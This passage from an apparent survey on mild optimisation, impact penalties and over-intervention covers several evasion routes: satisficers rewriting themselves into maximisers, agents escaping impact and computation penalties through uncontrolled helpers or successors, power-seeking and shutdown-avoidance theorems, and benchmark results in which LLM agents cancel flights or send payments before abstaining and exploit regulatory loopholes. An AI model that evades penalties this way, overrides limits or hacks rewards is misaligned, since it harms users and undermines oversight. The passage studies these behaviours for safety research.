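A margin can also protect against errors in the agent's estimates. The option that looks best is often one whose score the agent has overestimated, so a small apparent gain may be no gain at all. Safe policy improvement bases the test on the data. The baseline here is usually an existing policy that acts, not a no-op. A new policy π is a safe improvement on the baseline policy π_b if

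ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ,

where ρ is the expected total reward, ζ is a permitted shortfall and δ is the permitted chance of failure. As *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the shortfall means that the new policy may not be an improvement at all.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) trains an agent from a fixed set of records, without further access to the environment. If the records contain an action fewer than N times in a given state, the agent takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions recorded at least N times in that state.

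Suppose the records cover 1,000 nights on which careful operators dealt with full disks, and N is 50. The operators wiped the archive on only ten of those nights, so the agent keeps the probability of wiping it at 1%. It assigns the other 99% to deleting the logs, the highest-scoring option it has enough evidence about. The resulting policy has a true worth of 4.05, compared with 1.55 for the operators.

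If N were 5, the agent would have enough evidence about the archive and would wipe it every time. The records would support this choice, because wiping the archive does free 400 GB. Safe policy improvement protects against mistakes in estimating the score, but not against a score that measures the wrong thing.

The full guarantee also needs a lot of data. The formula that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 1.3 million records of every action in every state for a server with 12 states and 5 actions, if the planning horizon is about ten steps, the permitted shortfall is a tenth of the maximum value and the chance of failure is 5%. Their method lets the designer choose a much smaller N, but this weakens the guarantee. In tests with 100,000 generated datasets per setting, their algorithms did better than existing ones both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A variant that may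 also drop rare actions has no such guarantee, but it was even safer in the experiments.

Other methods test the finished policy before adopting it. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the learner can abstain when it is unsure and let the baseline policy decide. The learner adopts the combined policy only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement supports the change. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the rate of adopting a worse policy stayed at or below 5%.

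*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies this test to best-of-n sampling from a language model. The system uses more than one sample only if the lower bound on the improvement over a single sample is positive. The paper calls this a no-harm guarantee, but the proof covers only the limit of very large samples.

An agent that learns on the job faces a harder problem, because it has to try uncertain actions in order to gather evidence. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their rule is that, at every step,

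total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × total the default action would have earned.

With α = 0.1, an agent builds up a surplus by playing the default and uses it to try other actions. If the default earns 0.5 per round, the agent must average at least 0.45 per round to stay within the rule, so each default round adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untried action might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the agent needs nine default rounds before the first trial.

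Conservative UCB, the algorithm Wu and colleagues proposed, finds the action an optimistic learner would try next and makes a pessimistic estimate of the surplus after trying it. If the estimate is negative, the algorithm plays the default instead. Wu and colleagues proved that this check adds a fixed amount to the regret, whereas building up a large surplus before starting to learn multiplies the regret.

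A true no-op is a poor default here. If doing nothing earns 0 and other actions can lose something, the agent never builds a surplus, so the rule never permits its first experiment. The rule also limits only the cumulative shortfall, so it can allow a large single loss. An agent that earned 10 a night from its default would gain 1 of surplus each night, and after 99 nights the rule would let it wipe the archive. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the idea to sequences of decisions, says that matching or beating the baseline at every step would be desirable but is impossible.

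### Harm as a loss compared with the default

Two policies with the same average result can differ in whether they leave anyone worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Four in five patients survive under either treatment. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of those killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without treatment.

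They define the harm of an action a with outcome y as

h = E[max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))],

where U is the utility of the affected person, ā is a default action and y* is what would have happened under it. The expectation covers every y* consistent with what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. An action's expected utility minus the default's always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0 and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1, so someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Subtracting an extra λ × h from the utility breaks the tie in favour of treatment 1.

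Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and cancels the investment if it is risk-averse enough, because it treats losses it causes the same as those the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm either multiplies the stake by 20 or makes the safe trade, depending on λ. From their figures, it switches at a λ of about 12, going straight from the most extreme option to a harmless one, as on the disk.

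Richens and colleagues also proved that no objective based only on the context, the action and the outcome can reliably avoid needless harm. Under mild assumptions, for any such objective, some change in how outcomes come about would make maximising it needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. The harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, which outcome statistics alone can't reveal.

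In a model of the drug aripiprazole built from trial data, applying the measure with λ = 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. More generally, a dose somewhat below the most effective one could avoid 90% of the harm while losing 2% of the effect.

The method needs a causal model and, more importantly, the person's real utility. If utility on the server were measured in gigabytes freed, no option would count as harmful, because none frees less than doing nothing. Even with the owner's real utility, deleting the logs on the full disk has zero harm, because the owner loses the logs but gains a backup and is better off overall.

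The result also depends on the default. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging negligence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which offers a rival definition, gives an example in which Veronica rescues Betty. Whether the rescue harms Betty depends on how well off she is in the default.

### Why leaving things alone can protect against an incomplete goal

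Designers usually know only part of the true utility. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this case and shows what a baseline can do in it. People in the model care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent's score includes only J of these attributes, where J < L.

The agent raises its score by taking resources from the attributes the designer did not mention. If it settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. Suppose also that a large enough change in any direction makes the world impossible or undesirable. Then, for any given level of utility, the agent ends up below that level if at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the designer mentioned.

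Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is their sum. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The score covers only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and nothing can fall below 0. Utility starts at 16. An unrestricted agent raises revenue and engagement to 7.1 each but reduces the other two to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. An agent that has to leave diversity and well-being at 6 can raise revenue and engagement only to 3.7 each, but utility rises to 19.5. The best possible allocation gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20.

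Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general point. If the agent's score equals the true utility with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values, then every gain in the score is an equal gain in utility as long as the agent keeps those attributes unchanged. On the server, an agent that preserved the contents of the logs and the archive could still compress the logs, which would be its highest-scoring choice.

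The result assumes that the score correctly weighs the attributes it includes. It also assumes that the agent can hold a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard as hard to do reliably. In their model, nobody else changes anything. Where other people are active, an agent that held everything at its starting value would interfere with them, like the agent that takes sushi away from a customer.

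### When every action looks large

Keeping unmentioned attributes constant is hardest in a chaotic environment, where tiny disturbances grow into large differences and every action leads to a world far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues describe the result as an incentive for inaction. At most values of λ the agent does nothing, and when the designer lowers λ enough for it to act, the penalty no longer distinguishes harmful changes from meaningless ones.

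A small amount of this noise is enough to stop the server agent from choosing log compression at any λ. Suppose the deviation measure also registers the spinning fan, the warmer room and everything that follows from them, and that this adds 1.4 to the measured deviation of every action except doing nothing. The agent then wipes the archive if λ is below about 6.5 and does nothing if λ is higher.

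If the noise adds 1,000 to every action, a budget works only if the designer can set the cap between 1,002 and 1,060. Least-impact satisficing still picks compression, because adding the same amount to every action does not change their order. But if the noise differed randomly between actions by tens of units, the order would depend largely on luck.

The problem is worst when ordinary actions, such as moving around, have chaotic effects. An environment that is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing weapons, is less of a problem, because the agent rarely needs those actions. Better forecasting makes paralysis more likely, because an agent that foresees more consequences of each action also measures a larger departure from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, because agents need good predictions to avoid side effects.

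Describing the world more coarsely helps a little, although chaos can also change coarse facts such as the weather. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, is more promising, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this.

### Heavier penalties for listed outcomes

A designer can avoid paralysis by penalising only particular bad outcomes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested how much the size of such penalties matters. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulated environments, leaving out amendments that had closed known loopholes. They trained the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B to write strategies that scored well, without asking it to look for loopholes. A second model simulated each strategy's results. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it to the next prompt.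 Under the standard scoring, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the missing amendments had closed.

The scoring rules listed both gains and losses. In the social media environment, for example, 1,000 views added 1 point and an account suspension subtracted 100. Liu and colleagues multiplied the losses by λ, trying values of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20, and left the gains unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of loopholes found stayed largely flat. Even at λ = 20, when a suspension subtracted 2,000 points, the model found most of them.

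This λ scales penalties for outcomes that somebody listed, so the experiment does not test a penalty for departing from a baseline. The result is likely because a loophole complies with the rules as written. A strategy that never triggers a suspension incurs no extra penalty when the penalty for suspension rises twentyfold.

Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at five strengths in three of the environments. The average share of loopholes found was between 0.67 and 0.73 at every strength, compared with 0.70 without the penalty. This comes closer to testing a penalty on departure from a baseline, though the baseline was not inaction.

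Their measure also counts a loophole as found if any successful strategy during training used it, so it could stay the same even if heavier penalties made the model exploit loopholes less often.

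## Successors, helpers and repeated choices

So far, each rule has restrained one decision by one agent. A real server agent can also install software, and it works on the same disk every night. Suppose it has a sixth option, M, installing a second program that frees as much disk space as possible. That program wipes the shared archive, so M scores 400 GB and has a true worth of −90, the same as wiping the archive directly. But installing a program changes very little by itself, and the second program follows none of the first agent's rules.

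### Does a satisficer stay a satisficer?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to modify itself can easily meet its threshold by becoming a maximiser. The threshold applies to expected value, so a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips meets it once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the two are otherwise alike, the expected score is at least as high with a maximiser at work as with a satisficer.
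2. If a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it can therefore also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to that maximiser.
3. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, turning into a maximiser is the easier way.

Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless there are very well-designed rules against such steps. He allowed one exception to the first step, for worlds where others punish an agent specifically for being a maximiser.

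The first two steps show that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it is likely to. A satisficer has no preference between acceptable options, so "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong. The third step adds the assumptions that the agent favours easy options and that becoming a maximiser is easy. Whether these hold depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable options.

On the full disk, with a threshold of 20 GB, compressing the logs, deleting them, wiping the archive and M all pass. If the agent picks uniformly among the passing options, adding M lowers the average true worth from −25 to −41. With ten different ways to install such a program, the average falls to −75. But an agent that considers options in order of their popularity among careful operators still stops at log compression, before it reaches M. The LessWrong topic page *Satisficer* lists a 2015 post by Armstrong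 called "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", a title that describes the problem better.

One of Armstrong's readers found a case in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its threshold. Sally, a satisficer whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she can have 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

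Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and stick to it, because one strategy that passes includes refusing the first offer. An agent that chooses this way will sometimes behave just like a maximiser, as Sally does here. Unlike a maximiser, it can still use its ordinary tie-break when several strategies pass.

### Ways to block the step

One obstacle is the effort of writing a new agent. Doing so takes far more work than freeing 22 GB directly, but it may be the easiest way to do a task that would take the original agent years. This protection is therefore weakest for large tasks, where people would most want it.

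A tie-break in favour of low impact can make things worse. Suppose the deviation measure counts only the installation of the second program, giving it a departure of 1, while compressing the logs has a departure of 2. An agent that takes the least-impact option above the threshold will then install the program. If the measure also counts what the program goes on to do, installing the program has a departure of at least 60, and the agent compresses the logs instead. The measure should count the files the program destroys, since the agent's score already includes the space the program frees.

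Designers could instead forbid the agent from creating or becoming a maximiser. One commenter on Armstrong's post replied that this would be very tricky to code, because the ban would have to cover anything similar to a maximiser. Another noted that a satisficer might build a machine that copies itself and makes paperclips. Such a machine would be very dangerous even though it is not close to being a maximiser.

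A target value doesn't rule out installing the program either, because an agent that only has to average 20 GB could do so one night in twenty, just as it could wipe the archive.

An agent required to keep its expected score above the threshold can do so by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reaches the threshold. It then receives no more information, so its estimate never falls.

Setting several thresholds at once helps more. One reader argued that an agent that needs enough of many things can't safely hand over to a successor that maximises only one of them. Armstrong replied that the agent could combine its goals into one quantity, the smallest surplus over any threshold, and a successor could maximise that. On the server, suppose the thresholds are 20 GB of free space and no lost files. A successor that maximised the smaller surplus would compress the logs, because every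 larger deletion loses files. Armstrong is right that an agent with several thresholds can still create a maximiser, but this maximiser does no harm unless it can damage something the thresholds leave out.

### Keeping options open

Even a satisficer that never changes itself may tend to avoid being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, count how many of an agent's possible goals favour keeping more outcomes available.

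Their small example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. The maximiser takes the best outcome, while the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

| Worth of the ghost | Number of goals | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
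|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Never | Half the time |
| 5 | 2 | Always | Half the time |
| 0 | 2 | Always | Always |

Averaged over the six goals, both agents survive two times in three. An agent that picked an outcome at random would survive just as often, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive. Any rule that depends only on the outcomes' values gives the same average, because swapping the values of two outcomes also swaps their chances of being chosen.

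The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger one that contains n rearranged copies of it. However values are first assigned to the outcomes, at least n times as many reassignments of those values favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximisers, satisficers, best-of-n sampling and agents that minimise their score. They write that two-thirds of the goals in the Pac-Man example strictly favour survival under each rule they tabulate, but their figures for the satisficer show only one-third, with ties for the rest. The theorem still holds because no goal makes the satisficer favour death.

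The theorem also covers quantilizers, but only those with a uniform base distribution over outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a quantilizer built on human behaviour.

The count has to be over final outcomes that the agent can reach. Suppose an agent has five possible first moves and four of them kill it. Most goals lead it to a fatal move if it chooses by the value of the move, but to the one safe move if it chooses by where it will end up. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where far more outcomes lie outside the first room than inside it. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave that room, whatever goal it is given. Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to strengthen as learning algorithms improve.

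Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of these results can tell us what a particular agent will do. He mainly targets the 2021 theorem about maximisers that Turner and Tadepalli generalised, but he expects many of his objections to apply to their generalisation too.

The theorem counts every rearrangement of an agent's values equally, but training doesn't choose values by shuffling them. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that most rearrangements favor a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

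He also shows that the count depends heavily on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose the single switched-off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, so an agent that wouldn't switch off could be induced to stay in Dreamland forever. If one replies that a capable agent would see that all these states are much alike, then the number of states no longer matters, and neither does the fact that being switched off is only one state.

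Power in these theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include helping people. Thorstad therefore sees a large gap between preferring more options and disempowering humanity. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

Thorstad convincingly objects to treating the count as a forecast, but the objection doesn't support thresholds. If an agent lets its operators switch it off because training gave it suitable goals, then those goals made it safe, rather than a threshold. The theorem supports the more modest claim that adding a threshold to badly chosen goals doesn't, on average, make an agent more willing to be switched off.

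### Helpers outside the penalty

A satisficer's tendency to stop doesn't pass to anything it builds. One reader of Armstrong's post thought the more realistic danger was a satisficer that builds a helper to gather resources as fast as possible. The helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs.

Two impact penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, have a similar gap because they measure what the agent can still achieve, not what its helpers can. According to Armstrong's analysis of such penalties, as summarised by Naiff and Goel, creating a helper can get around a penalty for gaining abilities but not a penalty for losing them.

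Suppose the server agent creates a helper it can't control, and the helper acquires administrator rights on every server in the company. The agent itself can do no more than before, so it isn't penalized for gaining ability. If the helper wipes the archive instead, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the archive exists, and this counts as a loss of ability, just as if the agent had wiped the archive itself.

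The loophole works only if the helper is outside the agent's control when it starts acting, because otherwise its actions count as the agent's. Creating the helper must also not incur a large penalty, and the helper must be free of the restrictions on the agent. According to Naiff and Goel, these conditions are easy enough to meet that the penalty doesn't really prevent the agent from gaining power through a helper.

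This is a serious problem for attainable utility preservation, which penalises gains in order to keep the agent from acquiring power. Counting only losses would close the loophole but give up that protection. A measure based on facts about the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of questions, would register the helper's effects wherever they changed the answers, but it would also register many effects that don't matter.

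### Twenty nights of quantilizing

A quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as its trusted source. The probability of a particular sequence of n actions is the product of n such probabilities, so a quantilizer that chooses afresh each time can produce the sequence up to (1/q)ⁿ times as often as the source would. The bound on expected harm grows by the same factor. At q = 0.3, the factor is about 3.3 for one night and about 29 billion for twenty.

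The larger factor matters only when harm depends on a combination of choices. If each night's harm is separate and the server starts each night in the same condition, the expected total is still at most 3.3 times the operators' total. But suppose the server holds three copies of its logs, and deleting logs on three successive nights destroys them all. The operators delete logs 9% of the time, so their probability of destroying all three copies is 0.09³, or 0.07%. The quantilizer deletes logs 30% of the time, so its probability is 0.3³, or 2.7%. This is 37 times the operators' probability, which equals the bound's limit of (1/0.3)³.

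Repeated choices also make a rare disaster more likely to happen at least once. The operators have a 1% chance of wiping the archive on any given night, which gives them an 18% chance of wiping it at least once in twenty nights (1 − 0.99²⁰). The quantilizer wipes it one night in thirty, so its chance over the same period is 49%.

A designer could instead have the agent quantilize one plan for all twenty nights. The harm bound would then be 3.3 for the whole period, however the choices interacted. The table compares the two methods, assuming somebody restores the server every morning. Some figures for whole plans are approximate.

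| Method, over 20 nights | Chance of at least one wipe | Backups that run | True worth | Harm bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy the operators | 18% | 6 | 31 | 1 |
| Quantilize each night, q = 0.3 | 49% | 20 | 103 | 29 billion |
| Quantilize the whole plan by gigabytes freed, q = 0.3 | 61% | 7 | −4 | 3.3 |
| Quantilize the whole plan by number of backups, q = 0.3 | 25% | 8 | 43 | 3.3 |

The method with the weakest guarantee does best here. Ranking whole plans by gigabytes works badly because almost any plan that includes a wipe outranks every plan that doesn't, so those plans with a wipe all make the top 30%. Ranking plans by the number of successful backups mostly fixes this, but the agent then does only slightly more useful work than the operators.

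To make every backup run, the agent would have to pick from the fraction 0.3²⁰ of plans in which the operators succeed every night. It would then behave as if it quantilized each night separately, with the same bound of 29 billion. Planning all the nights together lets a designer choose a tighter bound, but the agent then has to stay closer to what the operators usually achieve.

Limits on impact can also weaken with repetition. Suppose the archive consists of twenty folders of 20 GB, deleting each one counts as a departure of 3 from the baseline, and the agent can delete up to two a night. If the total departure is capped at 8 and the baseline restarts every night, the agent can delete the whole archive in ten nights. If the baseline is inaction since the start, the departures add up and the agent has to stop after two folders. That baseline can also encourage it to undo useful work, however.

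### Making the thinking itself mild

Another proposal is to penalise the agent for the computation it uses. An embedded agent reasons inside the world it acts on, for instance on a chip that uses electricity, so its score can depend on its own computation. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a LessWrong post, suggests that such a penalty could lead even a maximiser to accept a good enough plan.

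The post compares this to a machine that sells tickets with random values between 0 and 1, where the player may cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far is worth b, another ticket adds (1 − b)²/2 on average. When a ticket costs c, the player should stop once b exceeds 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, the player stops at the first ticket worth more than 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. The player is still maximising, but having to pay for each ticket makes them behave like Simon's house seller.

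The agent might avoid the penalty by moving its computation elsewhere or by building a successor that isn't subject to it. According to the post, however, the penalty still applies while the agent is making its first choice. Under pressure to decide quickly, the agent will probably take some ordinary adequate plan before it discovers how to avoid the penalty. A weak penalty could therefore partly prevent the agent from evading it.

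The protection may not last. If the agent has a 1% chance of finding a way out at each step, it has a 63% chance of finding one within a hundred steps. Even a partial escape reduces the penalty on thinking, which makes a full escape easier to find. The penalty would also have to cover the thinking of every successor without penalizing the agent for all future thinking by people. The post's author found the general idea promising but didn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness.

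In practice, it would also be hard to penalise the computation used to choose a plan without penalising the computation used to carry it out, so the penalty would favour simple plans. Usefully, it might also lead an agent that had finished its task to switch itself off to save computation. But simple plans can be destructive. To compress the old logs, the server agent has to work out which logs are old and check that nothing is still writing to them, while wiping the archive takes one command and very little computation.

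## Over-intervention in today's language-model agents

In 2026, several research groups measured how often real agents act when they should leave things alone. Each of these agents consists of a language model and a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. None of them applies a satisficing threshold or an impact penalty. Any restraint they show comes from training and instructions. The experiments therefore measure how common over-intervention is and what affects it, but they don't test the formal rules.

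### Bugs that were already fixed

A bug report can stay open after someone has fixed the bug. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, used this situation to test whether coding agents can leave working code alone. Their benchmark, FixedBench, contains 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks from open-source Python projects. They applied the correct fix to each project and then gave the agent the old report. The agent could add tests, comments or documentation, but any change to the code itself counted as a failure.

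The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. With the report as their only instruction, the agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Conditions were favourable because the agents could run the code and the latest entry in the project's history was the fix itself. When the researchers removed the history and left the agent to install the software it needed, Sonnet correctly abstained in 50% of cases, down from 65%.

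The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or make no changes if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

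The improvement came from telling the agent that it could report the bug as gone and stop. Asking it only to reproduce the bug did not help. Sonnet's rate hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 13 points.

To find out why, Gloaguen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, classify what Sonnet did in each run. Sonnet acknowledged that somebody had already fixed the bug in 79.5% of runs when told to reproduce and fix it, and in 81.0% when it also had the option to stop. It noticed the repair about equally often in both cases, but it was much more likely to leave the code alone when the instruction described doing so as a success. When Sonnet was told only to reproduce and fix the bug, 87% of the runs with needless edits included changes to code unrelated to the bug, and 47% included changes that had no effect on the program's behaviour. These percentages are approximate, because the classifier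 missed about a quarter of the behaviours that human readers found.

More reasoning effort made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini abstained correctly in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest. The increase may be noise, since the rate in the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, was 60.5%.

The better instruction, which gave the agent permission to stop, also made it more likely to leave the code unchanged when the bug was only half fixed. In 150 further cases, the researchers applied a weaker model's failed repair, so the agent still needed to change the code. Given the report alone, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to stop, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

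Both models thus left half-fixed code alone at least as often as fully fixed code. The comparison is not exact, because the half-fixed bugs were harder, and the two models solved only about a quarter of them even when the code contained no failed repair. Still, it suggests that the instruction made the agents more reluctant to act in general, rather than better at telling half-fixed code from fully fixed code.

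The instruction may still be worth using. With it, Sonnet made 15.5 fewer needless edits per hundred bugs that were already fixed, but 2.7 fewer successful repairs per hundred that were half fixed. If the two kinds of report were equally common, the benefit would outweigh the harm unless a missed repair was worse than about six needless edits. The 2.7 is uncertain, since the margin of error on each repair rate is around four points. On ordinary bugs that nobody had touched, the instruction did no measurable harm.

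### Scoring action and restraint together

An agent that never does anything would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only needless actions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building tasks in pairs. The agent should act in one version, but in the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the environment means that it should refuse or ask a question. For example, a travel agent might have to cancel a flight and book another, with a second version in which the requirements for the new booking contradict each other.

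An agent earns credit for a pair only if it acts in the version that calls for action and refrains in the version that calls for restraint. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that ignores the details and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments, and the researchers ran 17 models on it. The table shows some of the results.

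| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both versions correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, narrowly ahead of Opus 4.7, which was the only model better at abstaining than at acting. Multiplying a model's rates of correct action and correct abstention (0.905 × 0.654 = 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro) nearly reproduces its paired score. Success on one version of a task therefore gives almost no information about success on the other. If the models usually identified the one detail that separated the versions, success on one version should tend to coincide with success on the other.

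The agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. An impact penalty is meant to make agents more careful in the first kind of task.

In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent did the damage before abstaining. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking requirements were contradictory, which would have left the traveller with no flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a tool for verifying a payment was missing and sent $500 anyway. Checking only the final message would count many such runs as successful refusals, so Liu and colleagues also checked the record of the agent's actions.

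Agents that refused late usually had the information they needed to refuse sooner. Some tasks contained a problem that the agent could discover only while working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned the decisive information and the agent went ahead anyway.

Agents failed in about 40% of the benchmark runs that called for restraint, but they over-intervened in at most about 22%. In 17.8% of these runs, the agent withheld the action but never clearly refused or asked a question. This does no damage, but it is unhelpful because the user doesn't learn what went wrong. In another 19.7%, the agent neither held back nor refused. The 22% figure combines these runs with the late refusals.

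A language-model pipeline wrote the tasks and environments. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94% as well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so the rates of rare failures in particular models are rough.

### Calling tools without need

A simpler form of over-intervention is calling a tool when the model should answer directly, ask for details or admit that no tool fits. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this by testing six small open models (1 to 9 billion parameters) on When2Call, a benchmark of single requests. The models made a call at least 91% of the time when one was needed, but refrained only 2% to 42% of the time when none was. In one example, a user asked for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model called the tool instead of asking for these details.

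The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found some features that were more active before a call and others that were more active before a response without one. Let m be the average activity of the call features minus that of the no-call features. They fitted the formula

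probability of a call = σ(β × m + β₀),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If only the balance of activity mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would call a tool half the time when m = 0. In all six models β₀ was positive. Qwen3.5-4B had an 89% chance of calling a tool when the two kinds of activity were equal, and reached even odds only at m = −0.53. Shi and colleagues describe β₀ as an intrinsic bias towards calling.

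This interpretation is less certain than the measurement of over-calling. The point where m = 0 depends on which features the researchers selected and how strongly each one normally fires, so equal activity need not mean equal evidence. They repeated the analysis with other autoencoders and found the same sign in 34 of 36 settings, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one autoencoder, but every setting relied on the same idea of balance.

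They then tried to cancel the bias by shifting the model's internal activity by an amount calculated from β₀. In Qwen3.5-9B, this raised accuracy on requests that needed no call from 37.6% to 54.6%, but lowered accuracy on requests that needed one from 96.5% to 91.7%. Instructing the model to ask before acting when details were missing raised accuracy to 79.4% on requests that needed no call, but cut it to 67.7% on those that did. The internal correction did not help either of the two Gemma models, and it lowered overall accuracy in the smaller one.

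Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that coding agents act too readily because reinforcement learning trains them mostly on tasks that require a change. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. In a side result, however, Shi and colleagues could already detect the offset in Qwen3.5-4B before any of that later training. Changing the final stage of training might therefore not remove the whole tendency, although the two behaviours may have different origins.

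### Changing course more often than people

People also act when they should wait. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, compared them directly with LLMs in a guessing game for groups of 2 to 17 players. In each round, every player submits a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players have 15 rounds and cannot communicate. After each round, they all learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much.

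Keeping the same number is often a player's best move. If three players are together 30 short of the target and each adds 30, the group ends up 60 too high. The group wins if only one player adds 30 and the other two keep their numbers. The human players, whose results came from an earlier study, partly worked this out. In the largest groups, 19% of them kept the same number throughout a game when they knew the size of the error, whereas no model ever did.

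The models also corrected too strongly. A group that exactly cancels its error has a reaction slope of −1. The human groups averaged −0.77, a mild under-correction. The model groups averaged −1.39, so they tended to overshoot and swing back. In groups of two or three that knew the size of the error, people needed 4.3 rounds on average, while the models needed between 5.0 and 11.3.

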